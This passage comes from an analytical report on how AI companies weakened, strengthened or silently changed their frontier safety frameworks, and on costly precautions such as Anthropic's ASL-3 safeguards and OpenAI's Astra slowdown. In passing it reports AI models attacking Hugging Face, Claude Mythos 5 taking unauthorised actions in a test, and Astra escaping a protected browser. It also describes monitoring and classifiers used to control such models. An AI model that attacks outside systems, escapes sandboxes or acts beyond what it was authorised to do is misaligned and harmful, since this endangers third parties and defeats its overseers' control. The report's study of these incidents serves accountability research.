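The rewrites and missed deadlines described so far are the ones that journalists and critics noticed, so they cannot show how often companies weaken their promises, or how often they strengthen them without anyone writing about it. A few researchers have tried to count both by going through many companies' public documents. Zhu, whose totals for single revisions at Anthropic and OpenAI appeared earlier, has done this in the most detail.

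### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu's study, from September 2026, draws on every public version of twelve companies' frameworks. Seven companies had issued more than one version by then. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions. The revisions left out were mainly ones for which Anthropic had published a marked-up copy. Zhu counted 710 commitments in the twelve pairs, defining a commitment as any statement that binds the company to a practice, at any strength from "must" down to "may". A commitment that appears in several versions is counted once in each pair.

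For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage in the newer one that dealt with the same subject, and recorded one of these outcomes:

- Retained: it binds the company as before, even if the wording is new.
- Strengthened: it now covers more models, for example, or applies at a lower threshold.
- Weakened: it has moved the other way, for example from "will" to "may".
- Removed: the new version contains nothing that corresponds to it.
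- Relocated: it survives only in another document or as a recommendation.

A commitment in the newer version with no predecessor counts as added. The totals for weakening include the removed and relocated commitments.

Zhu then read what the company had published about the revision, such as a change log or a blog post. A change is announced if a reader would learn from this that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. It is partially announced if the company mentioned the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. Otherwise it is silent. For example, Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and in February 2026 it changed this to every twelve. In its change log, Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader cannot tell from this whether the discussions became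 more or less frequent, so the change is partially announced.

The silent share of a revision comes in two versions:

- strict = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient = silent ÷ all material changes

Microsoft made 21 material changes in that revision. It announced 3, partially announced 5 and made 13 silently. Its strict share is therefore 18 out of 21 (86 per cent) and its lenient share 13 out of 21 (62 per cent).

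### Which way the promises moved

Across the twelve pairs, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments and weakened 230 of them, or 75 per cent. They also added 173 new ones.

| Company (revisions compared) | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Weakened, share of existing promises changed | Weakened, share of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2) | 103 | 14 | 48 | 88% | 62% |
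| OpenAI (1) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% | 71% |
| Google DeepMind (2) | 23 | 17 | 19 | 58% | 39% |
| Meta (1) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% | 14% |
| xAI (4) | 43 | 23 | 22 | 65% | 49% |
| Microsoft and Naver (1 each) | 20 | 8 | 17 | 71% | 44% |
| All | 230 | 77 | 173 | 75% | 48% |

(The rows add up to 307 changed commitments, one more than Zhu's total, which makes no difference to the overall percentages.)

The last two columns differ only in whether the denominator includes additions. Companies weakened three out of four of the existing commitments they changed. If the 173 additions also count as changes, slightly less than half of all changes were weakenings. This choice affects Meta's result the most, because its 2026 revision added 57 commitments. A third possible denominator is all of the roughly 540 commitments in the older versions, changed or not. Companies weakened 43 per cent of these and left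 about as many materially unchanged.

The 75 per cent figure is the best guide to whether a published promise will hold. Anthropic's new Risk Reports, for example, do not stop a release, so they do not replace its pledge to pause for someone who relied on it. Companies also choose what to add, and can choose commitments that require little of them. The number of additions depends partly on how a company writes, since a longer document with more detailed procedures contains more commitments. Naver's older version survives only as an English summary, so some of its "additions" may not be new.

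Additions also matter, because a framework that loses several pointless rules and gains one good one could protect people better than before. A count doesn't show this because it weights every commitment equally. Additions and weakenings are best reported side by side, without subtracting one from the other.

Zhu counts changes that are partly looser and partly stricter as weakenings, and there were 54 of them. If all 54 counted as strengthened instead, which is surely too generous to the companies, the share of weakenings would fall from 75 to about 58 per cent, still a majority.

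### DeepMind's missing "2x"

Companies often removed numbers from their commitments about when a threshold applies. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) included a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model reached it if it could be used, or had been used, to substantially accelerate AI progress, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. In version 3.0 (September 2025), a model reaches the threshold only if it "has been used" in this way and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

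If AI progress were running at 2.2 times its 2020–2024 pace, DeepMind could hardly deny under the old wording that this was substantial. Under the new wording, it could argue that 2.2 is not enough, or that "historical rates" include the unusually fast years since 2024, which makes the acceleration look smaller. Removing the words "can be used" may matter more than removing the number, because DeepMind could previously have applied the threshold to a model that was merely able to cause the acceleration, and now it can wait until the acceleration has happened.

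DeepMind told readers that it had "sharpened" its definitions, so Zhu coded the change as a weakening that was only partially announced. In DeepMind's defence, the "2x" was an example, not a fixed limit, and there is no agreed way to measure the speed of AI progress. But these are reasons for DeepMind to explain how it will judge that speed, which it does not do in the new definition.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) identifies other ways the same revision weakened DeepMind's framework. DeepMind had written that it "will" update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, after red-teaming and changes to its threat models. Now it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. The revision also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Unlike version 2.0, the revised framework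 lets DeepMind consider how much risk a model adds to the risk from competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, went the other way. The company strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven.

### What the companies told their readers

xAI published no account of any of its revisions. The other six companies made 392 material changes in the eight revisions that Zhu compared, and announced 140 of them. Another 134 were partially announced and 118 were silent, so the silent share is 64 per cent on the strict reading and 30 per cent on the lenient one. On the strict reading OpenAI did best, with 57 per cent, and Microsoft worst.

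These figures also depend on the unit of counting. If a company says in one line that it has loosened a section containing six commitments, readers learn only a little about each of the six. When Zhu counted whole sections, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced anything in it, the strict share fell to 49 per cent and the lenient share to 20 per cent.

Companies were less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. The pattern held in seven of the eight revisions. The exception was Anthropic's 2024 rewrite, in which the company was slightly more open about weakenings.

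On the lenient reading, however, the difference almost disappears, at 33 per cent against 30. Companies left out improvements entirely about as often as retreats, but they described retreats vaguely more often. Structural secrecy, in which the people who write the change log miss changes they did not intend, could explain the complete omissions but not the vagueness, which looks more like an organisation protecting its image. Zhu does not draw that conclusion, and points out that the people who write change logs may simply be keen on the new measures they have designed.

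Publishing a marked-up copy of a revised policy lets readers identify most changes. Zhu examined one revision for which Anthropic did this, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the copy showed all five material changes. Anthropic's written summaries alone would have left two of the five unclear or unmentioned. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy for version 3.0, its largest recent revision, which contained 86 material changes. A reader of the announcement could not have fully identified 58 of them.

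Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without giving them a new version number, mostly to fix spelling or links. Meta's edit, however, narrowed which models its framework covered. The framework had covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but by 28 March 2025 Meta had deleted "match or", which excluded models that only equalled their rivals. Meta released Llama 4 eight days later. The timing is suggestive, but nothing shows that Meta made the edit with Llama 4 in mind.

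### How reliable the coding is

Zhu was the only person who coded the commitments. One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. Claude models also did the later checks. Anthropic is one of the companies in the study, but there is no sign that using its models biased the results in its favor, since only OpenAI has a higher share of weakenings.

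The main result changed little after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows. The share of weakenings fell from 77 to 75 per cent and the strict silent share from 67 to 64 per cent. A secondary result, the lenient share, fell from 53 to 30 per cent because many changes that had counted as silent turned out to be partially announced.

Two further Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. They nearly always agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went, although they found weakenings in 77 or 78 per cent of cases, compared with Zhu's 85 per cent. They agreed much less on whether the company had announced the change. They scored about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The gap between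 70 and 52 per cent depends on that distinction, so it is less reliable than the finding that most changes were weakenings.

Nobody has run the same count on the safety policies of banks or airlines, so it is impossible to say whether 64 per cent is unusually high. The count also leaves out companies that never published a framework and so have no public promise to weaken, including some of the rivals that American companies worry about. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-copying and hacking abilities without publishing the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

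### Before and after California's law

The silent share rose from 60 per cent in the three revisions before January 2026, when California's duty to justify material changes took effect, to 67 per cent in the five after. It should have fallen if the duty had made companies more open. The share of weakenings, which can also be calculated for xAI, fell from 78 to 72 per cent.

Neither change is strong evidence about the law, because a different set of companies revised their frameworks in each period. Only Anthropic and DeepMind published accounts in both. Anthropic's silent share rose from 56 to 67 per cent, while DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 per cent.

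The California law may also have failed to do what it was meant to do. Anthropic complies with it through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, not the voluntary policy that had 86 changes in version 3.0. The framework has a change log covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them, so nobody outside the company can check the log against the texts.

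Zhu sees another gap in the duty itself, because a company can justify a revision without telling readers what changed. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens their commitments. The penalty is also modest, at most $1 million per violation according to Stelling and colleagues. In the earlier invented example, a one-week delay cost the company 20 times as much, even with its rivals under the same rule.

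### Scores for whole companies

Wang and colleagues graded the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each company, using what it had published by 31 December 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. All sixteen companies had reported what their models could do, which helps to sell the models, but only five had reported safety evaluations.

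The lowest average was 17 per cent, for protecting model weights, and eleven companies scored zero. (The results table has 23 per cent because it gives Palantir full marks, while the text gives the company none.) A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The highest average was 92 per cent, for marking AI-generated content, but this is also misleading because companies that made no audio or images received the points automatically. The evidence stops at the end of 2024, so the scores cannot show whether companies became less careful in 2025.

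In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than discretionary ones. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, for the version of its policy that still contained the pledge to pause. OpenAI came second with 33 per cent and G42 third, though SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8 per cent.

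These are low marks against a standard that no AI company has tried to meet. It is more informative that a company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance. Most of the frameworks name no executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. Competitive pressure explains these omissions poorly, as it does the empty seat on Anthropic's board, because such appointments do not delay a release.

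The grades measure what a company has written, not what it does. xAI scored 75 per cent for its promises to publish risk information, although it had released Grok 4 without a model card.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost six or fewer.

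Much of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new questions and raised the standard for some old ones. It also scored four companies for the first time, all of them poorly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49. Participation is easier to compare across years. In 2024, 74 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, but only 30 per cent did in 2025.

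Many of the questions concern training data, computing power and economic effects, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. Companies have a reason to keep the first two secret, since rivals could learn from the answers, but withholding that information is different from dropping a safety test.

### Whether the companies in the race weakened more

The counts only partly fit the idea that competition was the main reason companies weakened their promises. If it were, the companies competing hardest should have weakened theirs the most. OpenAI and Anthropic fit this pattern, having weakened 94 and 88 per cent of the existing promises they changed. But DeepMind and Meta, which compete for the same customers and researchers, weakened 58 and 46 per cent, while Naver, which has never led the field, weakened 11 of 15, or 73 per cent. Most companies made only one or two revisions, so these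 differences could easily be chance. OpenAI's figure comes entirely from the replacement of a beta version.

The transparency scores are just as uneven. IBM scored 95 out of 100. The index includes five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, and all five scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. They attribute the spread mainly to how much each company cares about transparency, and less to pressures they all share.

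Companies strengthened only one in four of the promises they changed, which suggests that refinement alone doesn't explain the changes, because refinement should tighten rules as well as loosen them. But the same imbalance would appear if companies had promised too much at the start and later mostly scaled back, or if their lawyers wanted looser wording before a law took effect.

Individual changes can be more informative than the totals. xAI's draft of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues note that the final version in August left them out. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. The draft applied only to future models, so xAI had not broken it, and the thresholds may have been badly chosen. Still, a company under pressure to keep up with competitors would have had good reason to drop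 a threshold that its main product had already exceeded.

A researcher could test for race pressure across all the companies by checking whether they weakened promises that delay a release, such as testing by outsiders, more often than those that take only a few hours of paperwork. Zhu did not record how much time each promise took to keep, but has published the full coding sheet, so another researcher could add an estimated delay to each of the 710 rows.

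## Costly precautions that companies did take

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took several precautions that delayed them by weeks or lost them customers. Competition gives companies a reason to skip such precautions, especially when no promise requires them, so these cases are evidence that competitive pressure does not decide everything. The strength of that evidence in each case depends on how much time or business the company gave up and what other reasons it had.

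### ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time. It had not established that Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3, the threshold for significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but in its tests the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices on how to make biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that someone might be able to use it to make a virus like the one that causes COVID, or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic could not rule this out, and it called its decision "precautionary and provisional", as Obsolete reported.

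The main new safeguard was a set of "constitutional classifiers", AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material about these weapons. Anthropic also improved its jailbreak detection, paid outsiders who found new jailbreaks, and better protected the model's weights.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already required these precautions because the company could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic judged its own tests and the results were ambiguous, so it could have declared Opus 4 safe and outsiders would have struggled to prove otherwise. It also had a commercial reason to make that claim, since Google and OpenAI had both released leading models in the previous two months. This is the clearest case of a company keeping a demanding promise under competition.

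The burden on Anthropic is harder to judge. It had expected the security standard alone to occupy 5 to 10 per cent of its employees, but it had started work early, and there is no sign that the safeguards delayed the release. In the earlier calculation of when a promise holds, the length of the delay, *d*, may have been close to zero by May, which would have made the promise easy to keep even under heavy race pressure. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also amended the promise so that it no longer required protection against the company's best-placed insiders, and it kept this amended version.

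Its disadvantage may also have been short-lived, because OpenAI set out similar steps in June 2025 as its own models approached the High threshold for biology.

A senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told Obsolete's reporter in February 2024 that voluntary rules work only for a time, and that competition takes over once AI gets close to human level. On that view, a promise kept in 2025 is weak evidence of what companies will do later. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause fits this prediction well, but the precautions Anthropic and OpenAI took later that year fit it less well, because the models were far more capable by then.

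### The Mythos delay

Anthropic kept its Mythos models from general access until June 2026. Amodei has cited a four-month delay to Mythos as one of the company's costly decisions, and wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission.

Four months is a long time to go without selling a leading model widely. But the delay probably hurt Anthropic's sales more than its research, because a company can use a model internally while keeping it from the public. If the race is mainly about using each model to build the next one, a company gives up less by delaying general access than it seems to.

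Amodei defended the delay as a choice rather than a requirement of company policy. The delay is therefore stronger evidence than the ASL-3 case that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices, but weaker evidence that its promises work.

Government pressure is another possible explanation. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order came too late to have caused the delay, but it shows that the government was prepared to intervene. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own near-term interests, but adds that at other times it does not, and that circumstances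 sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious from outside.

### OpenAI slows down Astra

OpenAI slowed its work in the summer of 2026 for two separate reasons, an accident and a test result.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was forced to pause training after an accident in which its own models attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. No rule in the Preparedness Framework triggered this pause.

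The test result concerned Astra, a model that had not been involved in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

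Further tests confirmed the concern. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did well on that too, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running the browser. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, a level it had never assigned to a model.

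OpenAI estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the inference being monitored (inference is the computation a model does when it produces output). The share of OpenAI's total computing power is smaller. If monitored inference took up 30 per cent of the total, an invented figure, monitoring would take another 6 per cent, which is still a lot for a company that is always short of chips.

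On 18 August OpenAI said that its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", that many Astra workloads were still paused, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. OpenAI also warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, and it initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

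Unlike the two-week pause, the measures for Astra had some basis in an existing commitment. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. A threshold that OpenAI published in April 2025 therefore led it to restrict its most advanced model 16 months later.

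But OpenAI does not appear to have added the missing standard for Critical safeguards to the framework before Astra came close to the threshold. Although the promise required OpenAI to act, the company worked out the safeguards when it needed them and judged for itself that they were good enough. Twenty-five days after its first warning, it announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The safeguards may well have been good. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

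The accident also makes it hard to tell what the promise achieved by itself. By 7 August, OpenAI had been forced to explain how its models broke into another company. Even without a framework, it would have had strong reasons to monitor a model better at hacking than the ones that had escaped.

### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic paused some training that summer too. On 19 August, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's statement that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The two reports are hard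 to reconcile. Anthropic may have begun the pause after 19 August, although two weeks is short for "several weeks", or it may have meant that it needed no pause beyond the one already under way.

Each company therefore slowed down at roughly the same time as its closest rival. Whether or not they planned this, it would have reduced *v*, the harm each week of delay does to a company. Employees were also pressing for restraint. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it.

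Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had criticised its 2025 framework, called the pauses "a good first step" but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, hoped companies would next time slow down before an accident instead of after one.

### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

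Three months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced a delay at Anthropic. He said the company had made it "proactively" and that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

Press reports differed on whether Anthropic had delayed the release or the training of its models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the company was pausing the release of its latest model for six more weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported a pause in releases. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported a delay in training.

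The essay describes three separate measures, and the six weeks apply to only one of them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Johnson quoted the passage about the other two measures but combined all three in the article's opening.

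| What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls |

None of this affected the models customers were already using. Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to protect its model weights better and improve the next model's alignment. It said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

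The company had already transferred dozens of technical employees indefinitely from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This may set the company back more than the delay, because these employees would otherwise have been making the next model more capable.

The third change is a trial in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait is a first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

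Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. According to a footnote in the essay, Anthropic has not paused its smaller-scale research, which Rojas reports will let it recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

### The sceptics' reading

The November delay may not have changed much. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders have no earlier schedule to compare with the new one. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were false. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio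 and Accenture access similar to that of its employees. The evaluators might be able to see whether it slowed down, but they may not be free to report it.

Another doubt concerns Anthropic's motive. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes growing criticism of the company from AI safety researchers who had once been its allies. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Voters angry about AI had helped shape the midterm elections at the start of November, and Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had promised to make AI regulation a priority. Amodei's essay also proposed a law, and a company that wants to influence legislation has good reason to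 show first that it can restrain itself.

Precautions taken under these pressures still have value. A delay that a company accepts to please Congress gives it as much time to secure its model weights as one it accepts on principle. But if public anger led to the delay, the company may lose interest in the precaution when the anger fades.

The companies could also delay without losing much. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the announcement, so it had new products to sell in the meantime. RogerDearnaley, who defended Anthropic in the comments on StanislavKrym's post, thought that safety problems had already delayed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, and that Chinese developers were falling further behind. If he was right, Anthropic had less to lose by waiting. As in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a comfortable margin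 has less need to cut corners. The companies' actions in 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what either would do if it were about to lose its place.

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do serious damage. They may have thought it would cost little, or that a reputation for caution was worth more than six weeks. If so, the delay was hardly a sacrifice, and we learn less from it about how Anthropic behaves when safety is expensive. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI.

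The 14-day wait is better evidence of race pressure. The earlier test was what a company would do if its rivals were under the same rule, and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has given figures for both cases. He wants a law that would make every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, while Anthropic will try 14 days on its own. If Amodei means what the essay proposes, competition accounts for most of the difference, which is at least 46 days. Alternatively, Anthropic may want to start small because nobody has tried such a rule, or the gap may exist because proposing a strict law is much easier than following one.

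Some critics think even the longer delays would be far too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the United States is not that far ahead of China, Lifland wants it to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. By that standard, a six-week pause does little to reduce the danger, though it shows that a company can stop briefly.

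### Taking a precaution and being bound to take it

Anthropic could have begun pretraining in December without breaking any promise. It set the length of the delay itself, and the delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied. Under an obligation, the company would have to state beforehand what triggers a delay and what it must achieve before continuing, so that others could tell if it broke the commitment. The ASL-3 rule came close to this. The rule OpenAI applied to Astra had a trigger but no written standard for continuing.

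The difference matters most when competition intensifies. Suppose the six-week delay in the earlier calculation, which costs the invented company *v* per week, is also worth $150 million to it because it avoids accidents and pleases customers. When *v* is $20 million, the delay costs $120 million, so the company accepts it even without having promised to. If a rival catches up and *v* rises to $50 million, the delay costs $300 million, and the company can drop the precaution without breaking a promise.

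Suppose the company had promised to delay, and breaking the promise would cost it $200 million in lost trust. Skipping the delay would then cost $350 million in total, so the company would wait even with the rival close behind. The promise makes a difference only because competition has increased. While *v* was low, the company would have waited with or without the promise, so good behaviour when there is little competition is weak evidence about whether a promise is needed.

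A promise protects less if the company can rewrite it. If rewriting the rule costs $80 million in lost trust, bringing the total cost of skipping the delay to $230 million, the company still amends its policy and goes ahead, because waiting would cost $300 million. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks are promises of this kind. They restrain a company more than a habit of caution would, but the added restraint is limited to what an amendment would cost.

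Discretion has advantages too. Anthropic would not have made its November delay if it had done only what its policy required. OpenAI would have been reckless to keep training as before after the Hugging Face attack just because no rule required it to stop. A rule written in 2023 or 2025 could not have covered every danger that appeared in 2026. But a company with discretion can also decide that the next danger does not justify a delay.

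Amodei seems to accept that voluntary restraint is not enough. The essay calls Anthropic's measures first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". It also proposes a law barring companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match. Amodei suggested that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, determine when a pause is warranted. Under such a law, a company could wait longer than the government required, but not less.
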